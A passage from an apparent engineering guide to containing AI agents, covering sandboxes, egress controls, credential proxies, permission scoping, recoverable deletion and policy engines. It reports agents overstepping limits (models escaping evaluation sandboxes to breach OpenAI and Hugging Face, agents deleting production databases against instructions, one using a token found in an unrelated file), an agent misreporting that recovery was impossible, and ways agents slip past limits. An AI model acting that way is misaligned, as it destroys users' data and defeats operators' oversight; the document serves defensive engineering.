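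The harness also needs protection from the agent. Code that has taken over a sandbox can alter anything else in it, including the rules and logs of a harness that runs there. A harness on the host avoids this danger but becomes part of the trusted computing base, so a flaw in how it reads the model's output could expose the host. To prevent tampering and ensure that every command runs in the sandbox, a designer can put the harness on the host and give it no way to run commands outside the sandbox.

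### NVIDIA's mandatory controls

NVIDIA considers three controls mandatory for coding agents. The first is to block network connections except to approved destinations. This prevents an agent from sending secrets to an arbitrary address and stops an intruder from controlling the computer remotely through a program the agent has run.

The second is to block writes outside the project folder. Computers run some files automatically, such as shell startup scripts, so an agent that can change them can cause code to run later outside the sandbox.

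The third is to block changes to the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are. These files can contain commands that the harness runs outside the sandbox and instructions that the model reads in every session. Many are inside the project folder, where the agent otherwise has permission to write. NVIDIA would not let the agent change these files even with the user's approval, so the user would have to edit them by hand.

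NVIDIA only recommends blocking reads outside the project folder, so an agent that follows the three mandatory rules may still be able to read private files elsewhere on the computer. The egress control has to keep that information from leaving. NVIDIA also recommends asking the user about each exception separately, because a single approval that covers all later connections would gradually remove the boundary.

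### Everything behind an approved address

An egress control usually begins by blocking all outgoing traffic. The operator then lists the domains the agent needs, and a proxy checks each request's destination against the list. In the Cowork case described earlier, an upload to an attacker's account passed this check because it went to Anthropic's own domain, which was on the list.

Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as granting access to every function behind that address. An operator who approves ten services with 50 functions each has therefore granted access to 500 functions. Reviewing the list properly means checking what a stranger with an account on each service could receive through it.

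Anthropic fixed the problem by checking whose account a request would use. A second proxy, inside the virtual machine, intercepts traffic to the company's service and accepts only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make the server fetch data from other addresses. The check has to happen on the user's computer because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. The hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor had all been dependable, but a proxy that Anthropic had written itself failed. The second proxy is also custom software, so it needs the same scrutiny.

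This fix worked because Anthropic knew what its own service could do and which token to expect. An operator has less control over another company's code-hosting site or storage service. The *Balkanization* survey describes a similar approach for browser agents, called ceLLMate, which checks the requests a browser sends to a website instead of the agent's clicks. Any lasting change on the site requires such a request, but someone still has to write rules for each site.

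Broad lists of allowed domains are convenient because software projects download components from many places. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the documentation for a service that runs coding agents on remote machines, offers a recommended list of more than 100 domains, including code-hosting sites and public cloud storage, where anyone can open an account. GitLab leaves the list off by default and warns that an agent could send data out through the listed domains. InfoQ (2026) adds that approved services are riskier when used by an agent than by an ordinary program, because the agent can work out new uses for their functions. An operator can reduce the problem by downloading the necessary components in advance and then closing the connection.

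### When the sandbox does not start

GitLab's sandbox uses the runtime that Anthropic released with Claude Code. If the runtime is missing or lacks the privileges it needs on the machine, GitLab by default runs the job without a sandbox. The administrator's network rules also stop applying, and the only sign is a warning in the job's log. GitLab says this lets work continue when the sandbox is unavailable.

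A sandbox that fails open in this way is a probabilistic defence. Suppose it limits the damage from a failure to $500, but 2% of jobs run without it and could each do $100,000 of damage. If the agent is equally likely to fail in any job, the average worst-case damage per failure is 0.98 × $500 + 0.02 × $100,000, or $2,490, which is about five times the $500 cap.

Administrators can instead tell GitLab not to run jobs when the sandbox is unavailable, and individual projects cannot override this setting. But GitLab only checks that a command with the right name exists and appears to work. A project that supplies its own software image controls what that command does, and GitLab says it cannot guarantee isolation for such projects. For jobs that run without the sandbox, GitLab suggests a firewall on the host machine. That firewall would also limit network access for a project whose sandbox command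 does nothing.

Failing closed makes the sandbox's own faults more disruptive. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes a June 2026 outage in which new projects with the default setup could not start agent jobs while sandboxing was on, after a change to the default configuration conflicted with the sandbox's proxy. When a sandbox fails, an operator might reasonably let a job that only formats text continue without isolation, but delaying a job that handles customers' data will usually do less harm than running it unisolated.

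A sandbox can start properly and still leave gaps. GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* reports that the sandbox's settings file was in a folder the agent could write to. Changing the file would not have affected a sandbox that was already running, and according to GitLab's current documentation, the settings are in a protected folder. GitLab's service also runs a project's set-up script before the sandbox starts, with the user's access tokens available, so anyone who can edit the script must be trusted as much as someone who holds those tokens.

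Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of a related problem in Claude Code, in which code could run before the user had agreed to trust a project. Claude Code was reading the project's settings, which can contain commands, before asking for the user's agreement. It now reads them only after the user answers.

A working boundary can also hide what happens inside it. Endpoint security software, which many companies use to monitor employees' computers for signs of an attack, cannot look inside Cowork's virtual machine and detects only a single process on the host. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. A company may therefore notice misuse of the connected folder later than it would if the agent ran directly on the computer.

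### Changes after the incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity evaluations, and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were operating under reduced safeguards. The same month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems because someone had misconfigured an outside evaluator's environment and left internet access open.

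OpenAI temporarily stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it now requires stronger sandboxes for code written by models and for software that could be compromised while processing their output. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced permanent access rights. It also redesigned its networks so that compromising one job or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

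OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Automated systems look for signs of unauthorised access in the models' internal activity, reasoning and tool calls. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, to block internet access by default, and to keep the keys for the model's service outside the sandbox. Evaluators should also confirm that each task can be solved, because agents given an unsolvable task often look for other routes.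 For its own evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks apparent escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation.

### Whether capable agents make sandboxes futile

These incidents support a serious objection to isolation. Sandboxes are software, and software has flaws. If models become better than people at finding those flaws, they may get through any boundary engineers build. OpenAI calls its own incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to have comparable abilities soon.

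TechRadar's author replies that many sandboxes are easy to escape because they are badly built, and that OpenAI's incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured one. His evidence for the second claim is limited, because OpenAI had published too little for him to score its environment with any confidence on most of the taxonomy's seven layers. Better construction would probably have helped, but OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, and testing cannot rule out unknown flaws.

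One boundary does not have to stop every attempt if there is another behind it. Suppose each of two layers fails in 0.1% of runs. Over 1,000 runs, the chance that a single layer fails at least once is 63%. If the layers fail independently and an agent has to get through both in the same run, the chance that it escapes falls to about 0.1%. But if the agent keeps the access it gains from one run to the next, it can defeat the layers one at a time, and the chance rises to about 26%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on starting each run in a fresh environment and stopping a run as soon as someone detects the first breach.

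The layers of isolation also have to fail independently. Two containers on one machine share a kernel, so one kernel flaw can defeat both. A virtual machine and a firewall on separate hardware are closer to independent, though an attacker who compromised a shared administrator account could still defeat both.

OpenAI's review gives some evidence that additional layers would have helped. In later tests, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 with the harness and instructions used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face's systems. But the company had improved the monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so the result probably overstates how well it would detect an unfamiliar one.

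Many agent failures involve no attempt to escape. Microsoft describes an agent that uploaded a screenshot to a public website over an open connection in order to finish its task. A basic egress control would have stopped the upload, and even a modest sandbox prevents real damage from mistakes like this.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the boundary as an exact limit when the agent is skilled at finding software flaws. An operator can calculate the largest possible loss inside the sandbox but can only estimate the chance that the agent will escape. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to have the model under test try to escape before the real work begins, under close human supervision and without internet access. It recommends doing this inside a second sandbox in case the first one fails.

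## Limiting credentials, authority and the size of a mistake

A sandbox limits which systems an agent can reach, but the agent can still misuse the systems it needs for its work. An agent that keeps a database up to date needs a connection to it, and may be able to use that connection to delete every record. When Microsoft's agent shut down a virtual machine without finishing its safety checks, it had valid permission to do so. To limit mistakes like this, an operator has to narrow what the agent's credentials allow and set up the systems behind them so that damage is slow or reversible.

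### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a platform for creating and hosting software. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes, and SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* reports eleven separate warnings in capital letters.

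SaaStr considers the agent's access more important than the warnings. The agent could reach the production database, which held real business data, while it was still developing the application. The preview and live versions shared one database, which Lemkin had not expected. When the agent's queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands that affected the live data.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion. According to the software engineer Jack Vanlightly, Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got his data back. SFist's *Local company's AI agent panics, deletes production data* (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive promised to separate development and production databases. Replit's current documentation, *Development and production*, describes a separate production database for each published application.

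A similar deletion on 24 April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and its cloud provider published accounts. The customer, PocketOS, makes booking software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent found mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single request. Within nine seconds, that request had deleted the production database and the backups stored in the same volume.

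The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. By 27 April Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

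Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says nothing warned him that it could also delete volumes. He claims that Railway offered no way to narrow a token. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. The two are partly discussing different limits, since Railway's tokens can be restricted to one workspace, project or environment, whereas Crane also wanted to restrict the operations a token could perform. A token restricted to staging would have protected the production volume, but one for the whole project might not have.

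Neither case shows how common such deletions are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security software vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks that agents completed safely.

### Using a credential without holding it

Anyone who holds an access token can usually use it. If an agent can read a token, so can the programs it runs and anyone who tricks the agent into revealing it. Microsoft mentions a case in which someone steered a coding agent into reading its own process settings, which contained a live key. An egress control may not stop such a leak, as the Cowork upload showed.

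A credential proxy avoids this problem by keeping the real secret outside the sandbox. Azure SRE Agent's sandbox receives only a placeholder, which Microsoft calls a handle. Suppose the agent has repaired some code and wants to upload the change to one branch of a GitHub repository:

1. The agent runs the ordinary `git push` command. Git asks for login details in its usual way and receives a handle, which GitHub would not accept.
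2. Git sends the upload request with the handle attached. The request has to pass through a proxy outside the virtual machine.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the tool call now in progress, that the request is going to the approved repository, and that the operation is the approved one. It also checks that nobody has used the handle before.
4. If every check passes, the proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived real credential and forwards the request.
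5. The handle stops working once the request is complete.

If the agent follows a hidden instruction to send the handle to an attacker, the attacker gets nothing useful. If it tries to push the code to a different repository, the proxy blocks it. The agent also doesn't need to log in again when a token expires, because the proxy renews it. But the agent can push bad code to the approved branch, since the proxy does not check the contents.

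Secrets can still reach the sandbox if a permitted command returns a database password or a configuration file contains one. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model sees them, but such a filter can remove only the secrets it recognises. The proxy is also an attractive target because it can obtain every real credential, so it is part of the trusted computing base.

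A short lifetime reduces the harm if a credential leaks anyway. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends credentials that expire when the task ends. The agent may renew one for more time, but never for more permissions. The association gives the example of 100 agents that each take 2 minutes per task but use tokens that last 15 minutes, so each token stays valid 13 minutes longer than necessary. At 1,000 tasks per agent per day, this adds up to 21,666 hours of unnecessary access a day. But an agent working on one task at a time can complete only 720 two-minute tasks in a day, which lowers the total to 15,600 hours.

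### Azure SRE Agent and nono

Nono, free software that runs on a developer's own computer, uses the same basic exchange as Azure SRE Agent, which is a hosted service. According to Help Net Security's *Nono*, a tool holds a "phantom" credential, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real one from a secure store such as the operating system's keychain.

Azure gives each agent a microVM, and the agent's tools run together inside it. According to the project's own description, nolabs' *nono* can instead give each controlled tool a separate sandbox with its own files, network access and credentials, so a malicious component in one tool cannot simply read the files that another tool needs. However, nono relies on Landlock and Seatbelt, so all these sandboxes share the computer's kernel.

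They also limit credentials in slightly different ways. An Azure handle works for a single request. In nono, a tool's authority expires when the tool call finishes, so one call could presumably include several permitted requests. In an example from nolabs, the agent can use GitHub's command-line program only to list or view issues, which are reports filed about a project. The proxy adds the GitHub token only to requests that read the issues of one named repository. The first rule checks the command and the second checks the resulting web request, so a mistake in one rule does not immediately expose everything the token can do.

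Filtering requests by method and path works only if the service uses different methods or paths for different operations. GitHub's REST API does this for reading an issue and deleting a repository. The request that deleted PocketOS's data went to a Railway address that handles many operations, and it named the operation in its body. A proxy that checked only the method and path could not have distinguished the deletion from a harmless request to the same address. To block it, the proxy would have had to read the body, or Railway would have had to issue a token that did not permit deletion.

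Other products use the same approach, with differences that affect security. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes an optional setting that passes a real login token into the sandbox, which weakens the protection. Vercel, which hosts web applications and sandboxes, has its proxy overwrite any credential that sandboxed code puts in the part of the request where the proxy inserts its own. This would prevent an attacker from substituting their own key, as happened in the Cowork upload, provided the rule covered that service and the part of the request that carried the key.

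Grepular's *Auth Proxy Injection for LLMs* argues that an agent gains nothing by bypassing the proxy, because its requests would then have no credential. This is true for access to the protected service, but the agent could still send private data elsewhere over a connection that bypasses the proxy. nono's proxy-only mode blocks such connections by allowing the sandboxed program to connect only to the proxy.

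### The caller's authority as a ceiling

People with different permissions may share one agent. If the agent has enough access to serve an administrator, a junior employee could ask it to do something they aren't allowed to do directly. The agent would then be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

Microsoft's rule is that the environment may narrow the caller's authority but the agent must never widen it. In terms of sets, the permissions available for a request are those that belong to both the caller and the task:

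permissions for the request = caller's permissions ∩ permissions allowed for the task

Suppose an employee may read logs and restart test servers, and a repair task allows the agent to read logs and restart any server. When the employee starts the task, the agent can do only what both allow, which is to read logs and restart test servers. It cannot restart a production server, however convincing the employee's explanation is. If the task is only to investigate a fault, the operator can also remove the permission to restart test servers.

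Azure SRE Agent applies the caller's role before the model starts reasoning. Readers can observe the agent but not direct it, and ordinary users can chat with it but not change its shared behaviour. Operators can manage shared tools and settings, but only administrators can approve highly privileged actions. The role determines which tools and memories the agent has and which credentials the proxy may supply, so these limits do not depend on the model remembering an instruction.

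Shared memory can let a user get around a rule that limits the agent to its caller's permissions. An ordinary user might teach the agent to restart a particular server at the start of every investigation. The agent cannot restart the server in that user's session, but if an administrator later asks it to investigate a fault, it can find the instruction in its memory and has the authority to follow it. The ordinary user has then caused an action they could not perform themselves, even though the agent never exceeded its caller's permissions. Microsoft therefore also restricts who can write to shared memory and other shared settings.

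An agent blocked from an action in one tool may still be able to perform it through a different execution channel, as Microsoft recently found with its own agent. Withholding the permission from the agent's credential is a stronger limit, because the service will then refuse the action whichever tool sends the request. This works only if the agent has no other credential that allows the action.

### Whose identity the agent uses

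When a fault alarm or a schedule starts an agent, there may be no caller whose permissions can limit the agent's, so the operator has to choose whose permissions it uses. Even when there is a caller, designers disagree about whether an agent should act as its user or have its own identity. Anthropic leaves the question open and suggests that the answer may be a blend of the two.

An agent that acts as its user can use existing accounts, and services will refuse anything the user isn't allowed to do. But the agent also inherits permissions its task doesn't require. If a developer asks an agent to correct a spelling mistake on a website, the agent might also be able to delete the servers, because the developer can. The service's logs may record the agent's actions under the developer's name, which makes it harder to find out what the agent did. Stopping the agent may also mean blocking the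 developer's account.

An agent with its own identity can have fewer permissions and separate log entries, and the operator can revoke its access without affecting anyone else. It can also continue scheduled work after the person who set it up leaves the organisation. Limiting its permissions is harder when it serves many people. A finance agent that works for both a clerk and a director needs access to anything the director might request, and the clerk can use that access too unless something also checks who is making the request.

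A blended design gives the agent its own identity and attaches the caller's identity to each request. The service then allows only what both the agent and the caller are permitted to do. Claude Cowork partly follows this design. Its virtual machine gets a token with reduced permissions for each session, which can be revoked separately from the user's. Railway's newer connection for agents uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which workspaces and projects the agent can reach. An agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, so Abdelwahab's claim that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

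A service that recognises only one account per request cannot apply the blended rule itself, so the operator's proxy has to check the caller before it adds the agent's credential and keep a record linking the two.

With any of these identities, the operator must still decide which actions the agent needs for its job. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, who runs the security company Pillar Security, gives the example of an agent that reconciles invoices. It may read financial records and propose corrections, but should need separate authorisation to change a supplier's bank details or make a payment. A user who is allowed to pay suppliers may not want every agent acting for them to have that permission.

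### The worst loss before the agent stops

Even a narrow credential allows some damage, and the total grows until the agent stops. The worst loss can be written as

L = d × r × t − R

where d is the loss per action, r is the number of actions per minute, t is the number of minutes until the agent stops, and R is the value of what the operator can restore.

Suppose an agent mistakenly deletes 30 records a minute, each worth $20, and ten minutes pass before someone stops it. The loss is 20 × 30 × 10, or $6,000. If the database accepts only 5 deletions a minute from the agent, the loss falls to $1,000. Restoring 90% of the deleted records from a backup then reduces the loss to $100, compared with $600 without the rate cap.

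The stopping time includes the time it takes to notice the problem, decide to act and cut off access. Karliner advises organisations to test whether they can revoke an agent's credentials and stop its work. Suppose staff notice the deletions after two minutes and disable the agent's account, but the database continues to accept its token for another 15 minutes. Even at 5 deletions a minute, the agent could destroy records worth $1,700 in those 17 minutes.

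Something outside the agent has to enforce the rate cap, using a rule that counts past actions. The count should combine the actions of all agents that can affect the same system. The cap also slows legitimate work. Removing 3,000 obsolete records would take 100 minutes at 30 a minute, but 10 hours at 5 a minute.

A rate cap does not help when one action does all the damage. Crane complains that Railway had no rate limit on destructive operations, but the agent needed only one request to delete PocketOS's database. To reduce d, Railway would have had to refuse or delay the deletion of a volume in use. Likewise, if a single request can delete thousands of records, the operator has to limit the number of records as well as the number of requests.

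Operators who have never tested their backups also tend to overestimate R. Suppose a backup restores 90% of a $1,000 loss when it works but fails completely one time in ten. The average remaining loss is 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000, or $190, and the worst loss is still $1,000. The formula leaves out disruption before recovery, unless the operator includes it in d. PocketOS eventually got its data back, but its customers had already spent a Saturday working without it.

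### Separate systems, delayed deletion and backups

A separate test environment lets an agent make mistakes on data that nobody depends on, but its credentials have to be separate too. PocketOS's agent was working in staging, but the token it found also worked in production. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but confusing the two environments is a plausible mistake. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (July 2026) reported that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a database after mistaking the production environment for the test one. Such confusion does far less harm if an agent in the test environment cannot reach production.

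Some tasks require changes to production. Railway can collect proposed changes and show the differences before any take effect, so the user can discard a mistaken deletion. An agent with direct access to the underlying service could skip this step, as PocketOS's agent did.

Delaying a deletion gives people time to correct a mistake. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes how Railway's software schedules a storage volume for deletion in 48 hours and emails the administrators. During that time, someone can cancel the deletion and restore the volume. Otherwise, the software destroys the data.

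At the time of the PocketOS incident, this delay applied to deletions through Railway's dashboard but not to requests sent directly by programs. Railway has since extended it to both. The code that Abdelwahab published earlier also deletes a volume immediately if the request does not ask for a delay or lacks the user's details, though he doesn't connect this code with the PocketOS deletion. A safer default would keep the data when information is missing. The code already keeps the data after an error during the waiting period, by canceling the scheduled deletion.

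The delay protects the data only if the agent cannot shorten it and someone notices the deletion in time. PocketOS's database disappeared on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. People soon notice a broken booking system, but they might not miss an old archive before the deadline. Delays also use storage and postpone the removal of data that the owner has good reason to destroy. Azure SRE Agent is stricter and blocks deletions altogether, which would be impractical for an agent whose job is to clean up old files.

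Once data has been deleted, recovery depends on copies. A snapshot records a system's state at one moment so that it can be restored quickly, but it often sits on the same storage as the original. Crane describes Railway's volume backups as a copy "in the same blast radius". Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab says that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

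To prevent the agent from deleting a backup, the operator needs to store it separately and require a different credential to delete it. Even an agent that needs permission to create backups rarely needs permission to delete them. The interval between backups determines how much recent work the operator can lose. With hourly backups, the operator loses up to an hour's changes, whereas the copy Crane first found was missing three months' changes.

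Operators also need to know the recovery procedure before an accident. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes, although the agent had told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. If he had believed the agent, he would have left a working rollback unused.

### Harm that nobody can undo

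Restoring a database does not make leaked information private again. In the Cowork case, a backup of the user's folder would not have affected the files already in the attacker's account. R is close to zero for this kind of harm. A company can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but it has no similar remedy for a patient's leaked medical history.

A rate cap can still limit the size of a leak. If an agent can retrieve only 5 customer records a minute, it can expose at most 50 in ten minutes, rather than the whole database. The cap doesn't help when a single record is enough to cause serious harm. The operator then has to keep the record out of the agent's reach or prevent the agent from sending it anywhere. For the same reason, Azure's planned filter for secrets has to run before the model reads the tool's output.

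Payments and emails can sometimes be reversed, but the operator may need a bank or recipient to cooperate. A waiting period before the action takes effect is more dependable. For example, the company's mail system can hold an agent's message for ten minutes so that someone can cancel it. Some actions, such as shutting down a failing machine, are too urgent to delay, so the operator has to withhold permission for them or check them before they run.

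## How a policy engine decides whether an action may run

A policy engine can check an action just before it runs, which is the last chance to prevent harm if nobody can undo or delay the action. The engine's rules can use only the information it receives, so an engine that receives only the current action can cap a single refund but not the day's total.

### One refund from request to verdict

Suppose a customer asks a support agent to refund $120 for order 5531, and the model responds with a call to the refund tool. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes how FORGE, a research system that checks agents' actions as they run, would handle such a call.

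FORGE first intercepts the call, using a small piece of code added wherever the agent's software hands tool calls to the tools. This code suspends the call before it reaches the payment service. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does the same for agents in its cloud with a gateway between the agent and its tools. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a company's security staff can change the gateway's rules without touching the agent's code.

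FORGE then collects three kinds of facts. Facts about the action include the tool's name, the order number and the amount. Facts about identity come from credentials that FORGE has validated, so the model cannot gain administrator rights by claiming to have them. The remaining facts describe earlier messages and tool results that may have influenced the call. FORGE waits until its record of these messages and results is up to date, because a missing entry could lead it to allow a call it should refuse.

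AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor. For a refund, this means the original price has to come from the order database. If the engine took the price from the model's tool call, it would be checking one number from the model against another.

FORGE next works out everything that follows from the rules and the facts. If any rule leads to a denial, FORGE blocks the refund. If at least one rule permits the refund and none denies it, FORGE releases the call to the payment service. If no rule applies, FORGE applies the operator's default. After a refusal, FORGE returns an explanation to the agent, which can correct the call or try something else.

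Some systems can also ask a person to approve an action. Agentao, a runtime for agents inside other applications, can pause for confirmation before a tool runs (Jin, Jiao and Tong, *Agentao*, 2026). Cedar, the policy language AWS uses, has only "permit" and "forbid", but an operator can get a similar effect by refusing an action until the agent's history contains an approval. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came within the previous hour. As written, the rule does not use up the approval, so an agent could repeat the sale until the hour ran out. The operator would also have to count sales to limit each approval to one sale.

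The last step is to write a log entry. Jin and colleagues point out that without one, the operator may be unable to tell which call or decision caused a failure. To reproduce a verdict, an investigator needs the action, the facts the engine used and the rules in force at the time. Logs also help operators test a rule before it takes effect. For example, AWS lets them run a new rule in a log-only mode to see what it would refuse.

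### Why a prohibition overrides a permission

In Cedar, the verdict follows from one condition:

allow = at least one "permit" rule applies **and** no "forbid" rule applies

If no rule applies, Cedar refuses the action. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, so an agent cannot use a newly connected tool until someone writes a rule allowing it. Other engines leave the choice to the operator. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine for coding agents, and its example policies allow any action that no rule mentions. That suits an agent that runs thousands of varied commands, but it gives up the protection of a fail-safe default.

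Suppose a shop's support team permits refunds below $500, and its fraud team forbids refunds to accounts under investigation. A $120 refund to an account under investigation matches both rules. Some systems, such as many firewalls, apply the first rule that matches, so reordering the rules can change the outcome. Cedar denies the refund whatever the order, because a matching prohibition overrides every permission, including any the support team adds later.

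Sistla and colleagues proved the corresponding facts about Tether in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof. Adding permissive rules to a Tether policy never overturns a denial by an existing rule, and reordering the rules never changes a verdict. A team's own rules cannot get around a policy that the company has marked as required.

Exceptions are harder to write when prohibitions override permissions. If the fraud team wants to let supervisors refund suspect accounts, it has to write the exception into the prohibition, because a separate permission would have no effect. An overly broad prohibition therefore blocks legitimate work until its owner changes it. For payments and deletions, blocking too much is usually better than allowing too much, since a delayed refund costs less than a fraudulent one.

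### What the refund rules have to store

Brooker's sample rule, discussed earlier, permits any refund below $500, so a thousand calls could pay out almost $500,000. Cedar evaluates each request separately and returns the same decision for the same request regardless of what came before, so it cannot track how many refunds have already been issued.

Suppose the operator adds two rules, one allowing a single refund per order and the other limiting refunds to $5,000 in any 24 hours. For a refund of amount a on order o, the engine now has to check that

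a < 500, o is not in R, and T + a ≤ 5,000

where R is the set of orders already refunded and T is the total refunded in the previous 24 hours. After each refund, the engine adds o to R and a to T. If an agent tries to refund $499 on one order after another, ten refunds pass, for a total of $4,990. The eleventh would bring the total to $5,489, so the engine refuses it.

The table shows the most that an agent with access to 100 orders could pay out by making a thousand calls in one day.

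| Rules in force | Maximum payout | What the engine must store |
|---|---|---|
| Each refund below $500 | Just under $500,000 | Nothing |
| The same, and one refund per order | Just under $50,000 | Every order already refunded |
| The same, and $5,000 in any 24 hours | $5,000 | The above, and the time and amount of each refund in the last 24 hours |

AWS released Dogwood, a language for rules of this kind, in August 2026. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), its rules can test whether something happened within a period, how many times it happened, how many different values it involved, or what the amounts add up to. Dogwood looks up the answer in the agent's history and adds it to the facts about the request before Cedar decides. The check is still deterministic because the history is part of those facts. An operator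 could do something similar with plain Cedar by having the refund service supply the two stored values with each request.

Rules that use history can take longer to evaluate as the history grows. Cedar's automated reasoning tools, which can analyse what a whole set of ordinary Cedar rules permits, don't work on rules that use history, so anyone writing them in Dogwood has to rely more on testing. AWS cites the loss of this analysis as its reason for creating a separate language rather than extending Cedar.

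### How a correct total can still go wrong

A limit can fail when an agent makes several calls at once. In an example from AWS that InfoQ recounts, an agent is allowed to transfer at most $5,000 and requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, it allows all three, for a total of $6,000, because the requests arrive before any transfer has finished. Fifty simultaneous transfers would also get through and move $100,000. If the rule adds up requested transfers instead, it refuses the third one.

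The two versions of the rule differ by one word. Summing requests is stricter than necessary because a transfer that later fails still counts toward the limit. For an approval, however, the rule must use the completed response because only it contains the decision.

Deciding which history the rule covers is also difficult. In AWS's hosted service, each history belongs to one session, and whoever calls the service supplies the session's identifier. AWS warns that a new session starts a new count. An agent with a $5,000 limit could pay out $100,000 by using 20 sessions, so the identifier has to come from trusted code that the agent cannot influence. Adding or changing a rule about history also ends the open sessions. Their replacements start with empty histories, so an agent that has already spent its daily limit can spend it again that day.

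The service can look back at most 24 hours. That is enough for the daily limit, but a rule allowing one refund per order would permit a second refund a day later. The service also includes the current request when it counts requests of the same type. A rule that requires zero refund requests for the order would refuse even the first refund, so the rule has to allow a count of one.

The refund limit can still be enforced. The refund service's own database is a better place for the permanent list of refunded orders, because it records every refund, whichever agent or session requests it. The engine's history is more useful for rules that connect different tools, since no single service handles both reading a file and sending an email.

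### What a monitor can enforce

Even an engine with a complete, reliable history cannot enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out a limit for any mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops it when it is about to break a rule. Such mechanisms include Anderson's reference monitor, firewalls and most protection built into operating systems.

Schneider treats a run of a program as a sequence of steps. A monitor sees only the steps so far, so it cannot base a decision on what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. If a run breaks the rule, the monitor has to be able to recognise this after a finite number of steps, at a point from which no continuation could put things right. For a rule P and a run σ, the requirement is:

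if σ breaks P, then σ has a finite beginning σ′ such that every run starting with σ′ breaks P

Rules of this kind are safety properties, which informally means they require that some bad event never happens. The limit on total refunds is an example, because once an agent has paid out $5,489 in a day, nothing it does afterwards can change that. Schneider proved that monitors of this type can enforce only safety properties.

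Schneider describes such monitors as security automata, which are machines that move between states as they read a program's steps. His first example forbids sending messages after reading a file. For an agent that handles customer data, the corresponding rule is "no outbound request after reading customer files", and the automaton needs only two states:

| Current state | Agent reads a customer file | Agent makes an outbound request | Agent does anything else |
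|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean** (starting state) | Allow, and move to **Exposed** | Allow, and stay in **Clean** | Allow, and stay in **Clean** |
| **Exposed** | Allow, and stay in **Exposed** | **Refuse** | Allow, and stay in **Exposed** |

The agent can search the web before it reads a customer file but not after. The automaton only has to store whether the agent has read a customer file. Tracking a daily refund total works the same way but needs a separate state for each possible total and set of times.

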